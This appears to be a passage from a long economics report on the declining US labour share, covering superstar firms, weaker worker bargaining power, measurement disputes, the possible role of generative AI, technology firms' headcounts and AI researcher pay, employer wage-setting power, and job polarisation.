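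In the formula, α falls at large firms while m may not change. A labour share of 40% could come from an α of 0.7 and a markup of 1.75, or from an α of 0.44 and a markup of 1.1. The difference matters to the winner-take-all account because profit in the strict sense is 43% of value added with the high markup and 9% with the low one. With the low markup, most of what workers don't receive pays for equipment.

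Hubmer and Restrepo find that cheaper capital explains most of the fall in labour's share in manufacturing, while the shift of sales to more productive firms matters more in sectors such as retail. The main evidence against automation as an explanation for the whole economy is the estimate, described earlier, that capital's share of corporate income fell. That share should have risen if automation were the main cause, but the estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

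Large technology firms could have a different role in each explanation. They might be superstar firms themselves, or they might supply the software that lets a car maker or a retailer become one.

### Weaker worker power

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that workers may have become less able to get a share of firms' profits, even if firms have become no better at making them.

The formula α/m assumes that a firm pays the going wage and no more. The superstar with a markup of 1.75 makes a profit, in the strict sense, of 43% of value added. If a union wins a quarter of that profit for the staff, the firm's labour share is about 51% instead of 40%. If the union then disappears, the labour share falls by 11 points, though the firm's price, technology and market share have not changed.

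Stansbury and Summers estimated these extra payments, which economists call *labour rents*, from how much more workers earn in unionised workplaces, large firms and certain industries than similar workers elsewhere. By their estimate, labour rents fell from about 12% of the net value added of non-financial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. This drop is large enough to explain the whole fall in labour's share over the period. Union membership in the private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about 6% today.

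Their best argument is that American unemployment in the late 2010s was very low and inflation hardly rose, which fits workers losing bargaining power better than firms gaining power over customers. If firms had gained that power, they should have raised prices, sold less and hired fewer people. If workers had lost bargaining power, hiring would have become cheaper and unemployment could have settled at a lower level without setting off inflation.

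Against the view that weaker unions lowered labour's share, Autor and colleagues note that the share fell in countries with very different unions and labour laws. Their decomposition also shows that labour's share barely changed at the average firm, but this is weak evidence against the union explanation, because most firms are small and never had a union or a large pay premium to lose. If workers at General Motors lost bargaining power, the decomposition would count the resulting fall in labour's share as reallocation, just as it does when a large firm automates.

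The two explanations are also compatible, because a shift of sales towards highly profitable firms lowers labour's share less when workers can bargain for part of the profit. The same technology might therefore have left labour's share much higher in 1960, when workers had more bargaining power, than it does now.

### Other countries

A fall in labour's share across many countries would suggest a shared cause, such as technology, rather than a purely American one. Autor and colleagues cite work by Mai Chi Dao and co-authors, who found that labour's share fell between 1991 and 2014 in 29 large countries that made up about two thirds of the world economy. Of the 12 rich countries that Autor and colleagues plotted, only Sweden and the United Kingdom lacked a clear downward trend. The British figure may be too high because it counts employers' payments into underfunded pension schemes as current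 pay, although the money goes to people who have already retired.

Autor and colleagues also found patterns in European company data similar to those in the United States. They doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main cause, because European authorities have been tougher on large firms than American authorities have.

Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton dispute that the decline is global. In many countries, the official figures for companies include some housing and some self-employed people, and both can lower labour's measured share. After putting the countries on a common basis, they found that labour's share outside housing fell clearly in the United States but stayed roughly stable in most of the other advanced economies they studied. If they are right, automation is a less convincing general explanation, because German and French firms can buy the same machines as American ones.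 American technology firms would remain a possible cause, since they sell worldwide and much of their profit returns to the United States, but so would the collapse of American unions.

### The record low and the measurement dispute

American workers received 52.8% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Barr said in a November speech that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

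Labour's share of income fell again in the third quarter of 2026, from 94.4 to 93.7 on an index in which 2017 equals 100 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). The share falls whenever the labour cost of a unit of output rises more slowly than the unit's price. At annual rates, productivity rose by 3.6% that quarter and labour costs per unit fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), while the index implies that prices rose by about 2%.

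Another official measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all the income earned in the country. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure is lower partly because it leaves out self-employed people's earnings from their own work, while the total includes rent, even the notional rent that homeowners pay themselves.

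Some of the decline in labour's share may come from how statisticians measure it. The Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala estimated in September 2026 that measurement accounts for about 40%, or 3 points, of the 7.5-point fall since the 1990s (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*).

A tax reform in 1986 made it relatively more expensive to run a business as an ordinary corporation. Many owners switched to *pass-through businesses*, whose profits are taxed on their owners' personal returns rather than at company level. Suppose a dentist who owns a practice used to take $300,000 a year as salary, and now takes $120,000 as salary and $180,000 as profit. Measured labour income falls by $180,000, although the dentist does the same work for the same money. Autor and colleagues accept that this happened but say it explains less than half of the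 decline in labour's share.

**Depreciation.** The official labour share makes no deduction for depreciation. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so as firms use more of them, a larger part of value added is spent on replacing them. If a firm with $100 of value added has $10 of depreciation and pays its workers $60, they get two thirds of the remaining $90. If depreciation rises to $15 and workers still get two thirds of the remainder, they receive about $56.70. The official labour share falls by 3.3 points, even though workers and owners still split income after depreciation in the same proportions.

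Technology firms in particular pay many employees partly in shares or share options. The official statistics count this pay when the employee gains full ownership of the shares or exercises the option, which may be years after the firm granted it. Because grants have been growing, this delay makes the statistics understate current pay. The statistics can also overstate it, since shares that triple in value before the employee gets them count as labour income at the higher price. Even where correcting the error raises labour's share, the extra income goes mainly to people who were already well paid.

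The measured labour share also depends on how the national accounts treat intangible capital, which Duggirala's three questions don't cover. Statisticians used to count spending on software and research as a running cost, and now count it as investment. Suppose that $400,000 of the booking company's $900,000 payroll goes to programmers who write software it will use for years. Under the current rules, statisticians add the $400,000 asset to the company's output. The accounting change alone raises the company's value added from $1.5 million to $1.9 million and lowers its labour share from 60% to 47%.

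Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found that labour's share would have fallen little under the old accounting rules for investment. Autor and colleagues reply that these rules can't explain why payroll fell relative to *sales*, or why sales became concentrated. The newer rules are arguably better, because software is a real asset that belongs to the company's owners. If so, the fall in labour's share is genuine, but it reflects more investment as well as higher profit margins.

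Duggirala attributes the other 4.5 points to automation, weaker bargaining power and higher markups at superstar firms. Superstar firms of every kind, from drug makers to retail chains, so account for only part of those 4.5 points.

### How much generative AI could explain

Most of the decline in labour's share of income came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, too early for generative AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

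The recent drop is steep, though. The same Bureau of Labor Statistics index stood at 96.2 in the third quarter of 2023, rose to 97.9 in early 2025 and fell to 93.7 by the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different editions of the data, which the Bureau revises. It implies that labour's share has fallen by about 1.5 percentage points since 2023, and by more than 2 since early 2025. Even if AI had caused all of the fall since 2023, that would be about a fifth of Goldman's 7.5 points.

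Other explanations are possible. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, found that the return on capital in non-financial corporations moved to a higher level around the pandemic, before most firms had any generative AI. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon credits the recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and slower hiring after firms had overhired. He thinks AI has so far only added to concentration. His account is a judgement, not a measured breakdown, and AI use has been spreading quickly.

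AI can also lower labour's share before it replaces any workers, by raising the profits of the companies that supply it. Nvidia's annual profit rose from about $4 billion to $120 billion in three years. The increase equals about half a percent of American nonfarm business output, which would by itself lower labour's share by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Spending on data centres has a similar effect, because AI chips lose their value within a few years and the income needed to replace them counts towards capital's share.

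The first internet boom is a reason not to assume that the latest trend will continue. Between 1997 and 2002, payroll rose relative to sales in every sector that Autor and colleagues studied except manufacturing. They suggest that an unusually strong job market was responsible. Daco says that a few leading companies gained first in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages followed. But hiring is weak in 2026, so workers are less able to bargain for a share of the gains than they were then.

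## How many people large technology firms employ, and which workers they want

A firm's labour share can fall while its payroll grows, so the decline in labour's share doesn't show how many people the leading firms hire. People who say technology firms have concentrated labour demand may mean that these firms need few workers for each dollar of sales, that they want only a narrow set of skills, or that too few employers compete for workers. These claims can conflict. Two companies that bid tens of millions of dollars for one researcher want a narrow set of skills, but they are also competing fiercely to hire.

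### Sales and staff

Most of the figures below come from annual reports for the 2025 financial year. The General Motors figures are for 2024, because write-downs on electric cars distorted its profit in 2025. The headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic are press estimates.

| | Revenue | Net profit | Employees | Revenue per employee | Profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $216bn | $120bn | 42,000 | $5.1m | $2.9m |
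| Meta | $201bn | $60bn | 79,000 | $2.5m | $770,000 |
| Apple | $416bn | $112bn | 166,000 | $2.5m | $670,000 |
| Alphabet | $403bn | $132bn | 191,000 | $2.1m | $690,000 |
| Microsoft | $282bn | $102bn | 228,000 | $1.2m | $450,000 |
| Amazon | $717bn | $78bn | 1,576,000 | $450,000 | $49,000 |
| OpenAI | $13bn | loss | 4,000 | $3m | loss |
| Anthropic (January–June 2026) | $16bn | loss | 2,500 | $13m a year | loss |
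| Walmart | $713bn | $22bn | 2,100,000 | $340,000 | $10,000 |
| General Motors (2024) | $187bn | $6bn | 162,000 | $1.2m | $37,000 |

Excluding Amazon, the large technology firms fit the winner-take-all account well. The other five together employ about 706,000 people, a third as many as Walmart, and make 24 times Walmart's profit.

Their sales have also been growing much faster than their workforces. Alphabet increased its headcount by 4% during 2025, while its revenue in the last quarter was 18% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in both June 2024 and June 2025, though its annual revenue grew by 15%. Microsoft (2026) reported another 18% rise in the quarter to June 2026. Apple (2026) had record revenue of $479 billion in the year to September 2026, and its profit rose by 18% to $132 billion, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in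 Q4* (2026). If Apple's workforce has barely changed, its revenue per employee is now about $2.9 million.

Profit per employee is a noisier measure. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, but its net income fell 24%, mostly because shares it owned in other companies lost value (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

Anthropic's figure of $13 million is certainly too high, because the headcount dates from early 2026 and the company has been hiring since. With four times as many staff, the figure would still be more than $3 million, well above Alphabet's. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's net loss as $80.7 billion. Nearly all of that is an accounting item, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, because the company had issued notes that convert into shares and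 had to revalue them as its own value rose.

Amazon does not fit the account because it is largely a retailer and a delivery company. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but a worker or machine has to pick each parcel off a shelf and drive it to a house. Amazon had 231,000 employees in 2015 and has since added over 1.3 million, nearly twice as many as the other five firms employ in total. Its cloud computing business fits the account much better, and generated 18% of Amazon's sales and 57% of its operating profit in 2025.

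Amazon may come to resemble the other firms more. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that, according to internal documents, Amazon's robotics team expected the company to sell twice as many products by 2033 without hiring 600,000 people it would otherwise have needed. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

### Why revenue per employee can mislead

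A firm can have high revenue per employee even if its products take a lot of labour to make. General Motors has nearly the same revenue per employee as Microsoft, but it buys most of the parts in its cars, so its revenue reflects the work of suppliers' staff who are not counted in its headcount.

Neither revenue per employee nor value added per employee shows how much labour a product requires, because both can rise when a company outsources work. Suppose a company sells $100 million of phones a year, spends $60 million on parts, and employs 50 designers and 450 assembly workers. Its revenue per employee is $200,000. If it moves the assembly workers to a contractor that charges $25 million a year for the same work, revenue per employee rises to $2 million, although the same 500 people are making the same phones. Value added per employee is a somewhat better measure, because it excludes what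 the company pays its suppliers, but it also rises, from $80,000 to $300,000.

Apple's gross margin was 47.9% in the quarter to September 2026, so just over half of its revenue went on the direct costs of what it sold. Much of that money goes to companies that make the parts for its devices and assemble them. One of them, Foxconn, employs several hundred thousand people, though it also makes products for other brands. Microsoft also has outside manufacturers make its devices, and relies on partner companies to sell, install and manage its software.

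In the last quarter of 2025, Google also paid $16.6 billion, about a fifth of its advertising revenue, to websites that carry its advertisements and to phone and browser makers that send it searches.

### Kodak and Instagram

Lanier compares Kodak's 140,000 employees with Instagram's thirteen. Both headcounts are correct, but they are 24 years apart. Kodak's workforce peaked at about 145,000 in 1988. When Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012, Kodak was already bankrupt and had about 17,000 employees.

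Instagram can't have caused much of that decline, because about 97% of it happened before the app launched in October 2010, when Kodak had roughly 20,000 employees. Some of the decline came from employees moving to other companies with their divisions rather than losing their jobs. About 18,000 left when Kodak made its chemicals division an independent company in 1994, and some 8,000 more when it sold its health-imaging business in 2007.

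Kodak had other troubles. Fujifilm undercut its prices on film, then Canon and Sony sold better digital cameras, and finally phones replaced most cameras. Kodak had built a digital camera in 1975 but was slow to give up the large profits it made on film. Fujifilm lost the film market too, but survived by moving into medical equipment, cosmetics and other products, and still employs more than 70,000 people.

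The comparison also sets Kodak, which covered most of an industry, against Instagram, which covered one small part of another. Kodak made cameras, film, photographic paper and chemicals. Instagram relied on phone makers for cameras, Amazon for storage and phone networks for transmission, and all of these companies employed people. Facebook, which bought Instagram, had about 3,200 employees at the end of 2011. Some users now also earn a living from Instagram, which hardly anyone did in 2012.

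A fairer comparison still shows a decline, though a much smaller one. Meta's whole workforce of 79,000 is a little over half of Kodak's at its peak, and it runs Facebook and WhatsApp as well as Instagram, which has about 3 billion monthly users. The comparison between Kodak and Instagram therefore doesn't show that 140,000 jobs became thirteen, though it does illustrate how few people it takes to serve an enormous audience.

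### Work outside the payroll

Technology firms also depend on many people they don't employ. According to the New York Times, Google used about 121,000 temporary and contract workers in March 2019, more than its 102,000 employees. Around 390,000 drivers deliver Amazon's parcels for small companies under contract to it. Uber, a smaller technology company, had about 31,000 employees at the end of 2024 and more than 8 million drivers and couriers, many of them part-time.

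Other people earn money through a platform without being employed by the company that runs it. Independent sellers account for more than 60% of the items sold in Amazon's online shop, and Amazon estimates that its independent sellers in the United States have created about 2 million jobs. YouTube said in 2025 that it had paid $100 billion to creators, musicians and media companies over four years. In a study that YouTube paid for, Oxford Economics estimated that the site supported 490,000 American jobs.

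These estimates overstate how much extra work the firms create, because they don't subtract work that would have existed anyway. A shop owner who now sells through Amazon might have sold the same goods in a high-street shop, and some of YouTube's advertising money used to go to television. But the same objection applies to any headcount, including Kodak's.

AI has added two large groups of outside workers, data labellers and builders. Labellers write or grade the examples from which AI systems learn. In 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had taken home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. AI developers now also hire specialists. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts for this work, said in 2025 that it paid them about $85 an hour on average. Most of this labelling is project work that can end at short notice.

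Data centres need many builders and few permanent staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that one being built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would need about 1,500 construction workers and then about 100 full-time employees. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count. Some of that money will pay electricians and chip makers' staff, so Anthropic's headcount greatly understates the labour its products require. But electricians who build data centres need a new site each time they finish one, so demand for them depends on continued construction, not just continued use of AI.

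Counting outside work weakens the claim that technology firms need few people, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the gains go to a few. A driver who delivers for Amazon has no stake in the company and often earns little more than in other driving jobs.

### Local jobs created by technology jobs

Technology workers also create jobs by spending their wages on restaurants, haircuts and childcare. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated in "Local Multipliers" (2010) that each new manufacturing job in an American city led to 1.6 more jobs in local services. In "The New Geography of Jobs" (2012), he put the figure for high-tech jobs at five, with two in professions such as law and medicine and three in work such as waiting tables. If that were right, Google's employees would support several times as many jobs as Google provides.

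Technology workers' spending alone can hardly produce a multiplier of five. Five local workers at $40,000 each cost $200,000 a year, while the median American software developer earned about $133,000 before tax in 2024. The remaining jobs would have to come from the technology firm's own local purchases, or from other firms that move to the city to be near it.

Most later estimates are lower than Moretti's. Neil Lee and Stephen Clarke found in 2019 that ten new high-tech jobs in a British city led to about seven jobs in local services, six of which went to low-skilled workers. Low-skilled workers became more likely to have a job, but their average pay fell, especially after housing costs. Research on American counties by Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland suggests that a typical new job of any kind creates well under one additional job. However, a study of European regions by Maarten Goos,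 Jozef Konings and Marieke Vandeweyer found high-tech multipliers close to Moretti's.

The estimates vary partly because some cities build less housing than others. In a city that builds few homes, newcomers with high salaries push up rents, so fewer of the waiters and hairdressers they would have paid can live there. Moretti's data covered 1980 to 2000.

Ben Zipperer and Janelle Jones of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, found in 2018 that when Amazon opened a warehouse, warehouse employment in the county rose by about 30% but total employment did not rise.

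These are all *local* multipliers, so even a multiplier of five for San Francisco would not mean that the country had gained five jobs. If people in Ohio spend money on software from San Francisco, restaurants in San Francisco may hire while restaurants in Ohio lose customers.

### Bidding for AI researchers

Technology firms' offers to leading AI researchers are the clearest evidence that these firms want a narrow set of skills. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Meta then hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. That is as much per year as the combined earnings of about a thousand American workers on median full-time pay. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could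 have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description.

Many employees besides the stars also receive very high pay. Around the start of 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

Scale can explain offers like these even if the researchers are only slightly better than their rivals. An idea that makes Meta's advertising 0.1% more effective could bring in about $200 million a year. At a firm with $1 billion of revenue, the same idea would bring in $1 million a year. The reasoning is the same as in Rosen's account of comedians, with the employer's customers as the audience. However, much of the pay is in shares and may depend on targets, so researchers may never receive the headline sums.

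These offers are small compared with the companies' profits. If Meta paid 50 researchers as much as Deitke, it would spend about $3 billion a year, or 5% of its 2025 profit.

Hiring of AI specialists has also become more concentrated in a few companies. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked people who left AI jobs at one listed company for another in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most took 55.8% of these workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For workers leaving other kinds of job, the top 10% took about 83% throughout, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring.

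Part of the rise may have occurred because there were fewer AI jobs in 2010. Many of the firms hiring then probably hired just one or two people, which makes that year's hiring look evenly spread.

Firms that had already hired many AI workers found it easier to attract more. Li and colleagues estimate that an American company that had hired ten times as many AI workers as another would attract about 11 times as many new ones. For other workers, the figure was about 9 times. In Southeast Asia, it was about 17 times for AI workers.

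The leading employers of AI workers changed more often than those of other workers. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how many workers they drew from other well-connected firms. In the United States, 73% of firms in the top tenth for AI workers stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other workers. Technology companies held seven of the top ten places in 2022, and JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors held the other three.

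Investors seem to value success in this market. Firms that rose sharply in the rankings were worth about 10% more afterwards than similar firms that hadn't, though their profits didn't clearly rise. The higher valuations may arise because good prospects attract both researchers and investors. The data end in 2022, before the 2025 bidding for researchers, and count robotics and automation jobs as AI jobs, so they can't be used to tell whether the few hundred most sought-after researchers have become more concentrated.

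### How a scarce input can take the gains

The bottleneck model by Benzell and colleagues is a more general explanation of why a few people might gain while everyone else's work becomes cheaper. Digital technology makes ordinary labour and capital more abundant, but the supply of a bottleneck input, such as exceptional talent, stays almost fixed.

The outcome depends on how easily producers can replace the bottleneck with ordinary inputs, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. A low elasticity means that they need both. The table shows this for a simple economy that produces 100 units of output, half of which goes to ordinary workers and capital and half to the bottleneck's owners. Technology then doubles what every ordinary worker and machine can do.

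| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (before = 100) | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| Income of ordinary workers and capital (before = 50) | 44 | 71 | 85 |
| Income of the bottleneck's owners (before = 50) | 89 | 71 | 60 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ordinary workers and capital owners become twice as productive but 11% poorer. What they supply becomes so plentiful that its price falls by more than half, while producers compete for the bottleneck, the one input that hasn't become more plentiful. In this kind of model, further improvements reduce ordinary incomes whenever the elasticity is lower than the bottleneck's share of income, so the problem gets worse as that share grows. At an elasticity of 2, ordinary workers and capital owners gain the most.

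Benzell and colleagues support the model with evidence on chief executives and start-ups. Among 3,413 American firms between 1990 and 2014, a company worth ten times as much as another paid its chief executive about 2.3 times as much. At firms of the same value, pay was somewhat higher in industries that relied more on information technology. They suggest that such technology lets one manager control a larger operation, so that manager's ability has a larger effect on the firm's value. These are correlations, and chief executives' influence over their own pay could also explain some of them.

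The evidence on start-ups comes from a lottery for visas that let American companies hire skilled foreigners. Start-ups whose extra luck in the lottery was equivalent to about one more worker were 23% more likely to go public within five years. Because the winners were chosen at random, this is good evidence that skilled people were scarce, but it doesn't show that they were scarce enough to lower everyone else's income.

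The model is hard to test on the whole economy because Benzell and colleagues' measure of the bottleneck's income includes any monopoly profit. They add the pay of top earners to whatever income is left after ordinary labour, capital and taxes.

The model also does not specify who owns the bottleneck. If the bottleneck at Meta is its established social network, shareholders own it and keep the gain, but if it is a researcher's knowledge, the researcher can take it to OpenAI. The 2025 offers suggest that researchers had some bargaining power, but pay for 50 of the most expensive equals 5% of profit, so most of the income still goes to shareholders.

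### Employers' power to hold down pay

An employer can underpay its staff if they have few other places to go. Economists measure this by how many more workers a firm attracts when it raises pay. If a 1% rise brings in 4% more workers, the elasticity is 4, and the most profitable wage is 4/5, or 80%, of what an additional worker produces. In general,

wage = value of an additional worker's output × η/(1+η)

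where η (eta) is the elasticity. The more easily workers can leave, the higher η is, and the closer the wage comes to what they produce.

"Labor Market Concentration", by José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum, compares advertised pay across American local labour markets, each covering one occupation in one area. An increase in concentration from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 5% to 17% lower advertised pay, depending on the method. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated that the typical manufacturing plant pays workers about 65 cents for each additional dollar they produce.

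This is decent evidence that employers have power over pay, but weaker evidence that large technology firms are the reason. The most concentrated labour markets are in small towns, whereas technology firms hire mainly in big cities. Local employment concentration also fell slightly between 1992 and 2017, while these firms were growing. Yeh and colleagues found that the gap between pay and output in manufacturing narrowed until about 2000 and then widened.

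Amazon is the most plausible exception, because its warehouses can dominate hiring in a small area. When it raised its minimum pay in the United States to $15 an hour in 2018, nearby employers raised theirs too. Ellora Derenoncourt and co-authors estimated that a 10% rise in Amazon's advertised pay raised pay at other employers in the area by roughly 2.6%.

Amazon also runs Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay people small sums for tasks such as labelling images. Arindrajit Dube and co-authors found that a business that cuts its pay by 10% loses only about 1% of its workers (an elasticity of about 0.1), even though workers should have plenty of choice among the thousands of businesses on the site. At that elasticity, a business would make the most profit by paying about a tenth of what the work is worth. Workers may find it too much trouble to compare hundreds of tasks that each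 pay a few cents.

The best-documented case of technology firms limiting competition for skilled staff began in about 2005. Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm secretly agreed in pairs not to approach each other's employees with job offers. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, complained to his counterpart at Google, and Google dismissed the recruiter. The US Department of Justice ended the agreements in 2010, and the companies later paid $435 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers, or roughly $6,800 each before legal fees.

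Using salaries that employees had reported on Glassdoor, Matthew Gibson estimated that staff at the companies involved earned about 5% less than similar workers elsewhere while the agreements were in force. On a salary of $120,000, that is $6,000 a year, so the settlement repaid about one year's loss.

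## Whether middle-paid work has declined, and what caused it

The six large technology firms employ about 2.3 million people worldwide, while roughly 160 million people work in the United States alone, so few middle-paid workers could have lost a job at one of these firms. If the firms have reduced demand for middle-paid work, they did so mainly by selling software that does the work, or by taking business from companies that employed more people.

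Whether the middle has declined depends on how we define it. "Middle class" can mean people whose income falls within a certain band, people in middle-paid occupations, or a group whose share of total income we track over time.

### Income bands

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, counts a household as middle-income if its income, adjusted for household size, is between two thirds and twice the national median. For a household of three in 2022, that was about $61,000 to $183,000. The table compares figures from Pew's *The State of the American Middle Class* (2024) with a newer series in Pew's *Income class*, which uses different census surveys and counts only adults. The last row uses a different definition, from *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026) by AEI, a free-market think tank, with figures from a follow-up article in Civitas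 Outlook, *The Shrinking Middle Class and Booming Upper-Middle Class* (2026).

| | Below the middle | Middle | Above the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all Americans, 1971 to 2023 | 27% → 30% | 61% → 51% | 11% → 19% |
| Pew, adults, 1970 to 2024 | 26% → 30% | 59% → 52% | 14% → 18% |
| AEI, families, 1979 to 2024 | 54% → 35% | 36% → 31% | 10% → 34% |

In the first series, the upper group's share grew by 8 percentage points and the lower group's by 3. At today's population, that is about 27 million more people above the band and 10 million more below it. In the newer series, each group's share grew by 4 points. These are net changes between separate surveys, so they don't show how many individual families moved up or down.

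The timing only weakly supports the winner-take-all account. In the newer series, middle-paid work's share had already fallen to 52% by 2010 and has barely changed since, even though the large technology firms made most of their gains after 2010.

AEI's figures differ from Pew's because AEI's thresholds rise only with the cost of living, while Pew's rise with the median income. If everyone's income doubled overnight, nobody would change group in Pew's figures, but millions would move up in AEI's. Between 1970 and 2022, the median income of Pew's lower group rose by 55% after inflation. The group still grew, because middle incomes rose by 60%, which raised the threshold. AEI's measure is better for judging whether families can afford more. Pew's is better for judging whether they have kept up with one another, which is mostly what the winner-take-all account is about.

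### Shares of total income

According to the Pew Research Center, middle-income households' share of all household income fell from 62% in 1970 to 43% in 2022. About half of this fall happened because the group shrank. Even if its members had kept their 1970 income relative to the average, their share would have fallen to about 52%. The remaining 9 points of the fall happened because their incomes did not keep up with the upper group's.

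Measuring a group of fixed size avoids this problem. The middle three fifths of households received about 53% of income in 1970, according to the Census Bureau. Barr puts the top fifth's share in 2024 at 52% and the bottom fifth's at 3%, which leaves 45% for the middle three fifths.

Because household surveys miss employer-paid health insurance, many government benefits and much of the income at the very top, Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2018) used tax records to help divide total national income among adults. They estimate that the top 1% received about 20% of pre-tax income in 2014, nearly twice its share in 1980. Over those years, average pre-tax income hardly grew for the bottom half of adults and rose 42% for the next 40%, compared with 61% for all adults. After taxes and transfers, the bottom half gained 21% and the next 40% gained 49%.

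Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government economists, used similar records and found much less change. Their 2024 paper estimates that the top 1% received about 14% of pre-tax income in 2019, up from 9% or 10% around 1980. After taxes and transfers, its share was about 9%, almost the same as in the early 1960s.

Much of the dispute is about how to allocate income missing from tax returns, which cover only about 60% of national income. Piketty and his co-authors assigned business owners' unreported income largely in proportion to the income they reported, which puts a lot of it at the top. Auten and Splinter used tax audit data, which show more of it going to people who reported little. Piketty and his co-authors reply that ordinary audits miss the more sophisticated evasion of the very rich. The teams also disagree about who benefits from government spending on things like defence,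 which nobody receives as cash.

The treatment of taxes and transfers matters a great deal for living standards, but less for the winner-take-all account, which is about what markets pay people before taxes and transfers. Both teams find that the top 1% gained in pre-tax income, but their estimates of the gain differ by a factor of about two.

### Job polarisation and the task model

The decline is clearest when jobs are grouped by occupation. The economist David Autor calculated that sales, office, production and repair jobs, along with machine operators and labourers, made up 60% of American employment in 1979 and 46% in 2012. The share was roughly 40% in 2024 by the current official categories, which don't match his exactly. Highly paid professional and managerial jobs grew, and so did low-paid work such as cleaning, care and food service. Economists call this pattern *job polarisation*.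 Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons also found it in 16 western European countries, where the share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by about 9 percentage points between 1993 and 2010.

The usual explanation comes from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Computers are good at *routine* tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. Middle-paid jobs contained many of these. A lawyer's judgement was hard to write down as rules, but so was a cleaner's ability to find her way around a cluttered room. In their model, output is

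Y = (R + K)^α × N^(1−α)

where R is routine labour, K is computer capital, N is non-routine labour and α is the share of income that goes to routine work. Because R and K are perfect substitutes, a routine worker can't earn more than a computer costs for the same work. If α is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, routine wages halve and non-routine wages double. Routine workers then have a strong reason to look for other jobs, and for those without a degree the available jobs were often in low-paid services.

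Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a more general version, in which production consists of many tasks that either workers or machines can do. Suppose workers do 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks and receive 60% of income. If machines take over six of those tasks, the workers' share falls to 54%. Their total pay then falls by 10% unless output grows, and it must grow by 11% for them to break even. If the machines do the six tasks 30% more cheaply, total costs fall by only about 2%, far too little to raise output by 11%. Automation therefore hurts wages most when it replaces workers without saving much money.

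New tasks can make up for the ones workers lose. Autor, Caroline Chin, Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, much of this new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, so middle-paid workers have gained few new tasks to replace the ones they lost.

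Occupations can polarise without pay polarising, because wages vary within each occupation and some electricians earn more than some lawyers. Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn sorted American workers by their own hourly wages instead of their occupation's average wage, and found no consistent sign of jobs moving from the middle of the wage distribution to both ends.

### How much of the change in wages is due to automation

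In 2022, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much of the change in American wages between 1980 and 2016 automation can explain. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. They measured how much labour's share of income had fallen in each industry, and how much of that fall was associated with the use of robots, specialised machinery and software. They then assigned the task losses from automation to the groups that had held routine jobs in those industries in 1980.

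A group of workers that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another group had wage growth about 16% lower. Lost tasks account for 50% to 70% of the changes in wages between groups. Men who had not finished high school were among the hardest hit, and the model implies that automation lowered their real wages by about 9%.

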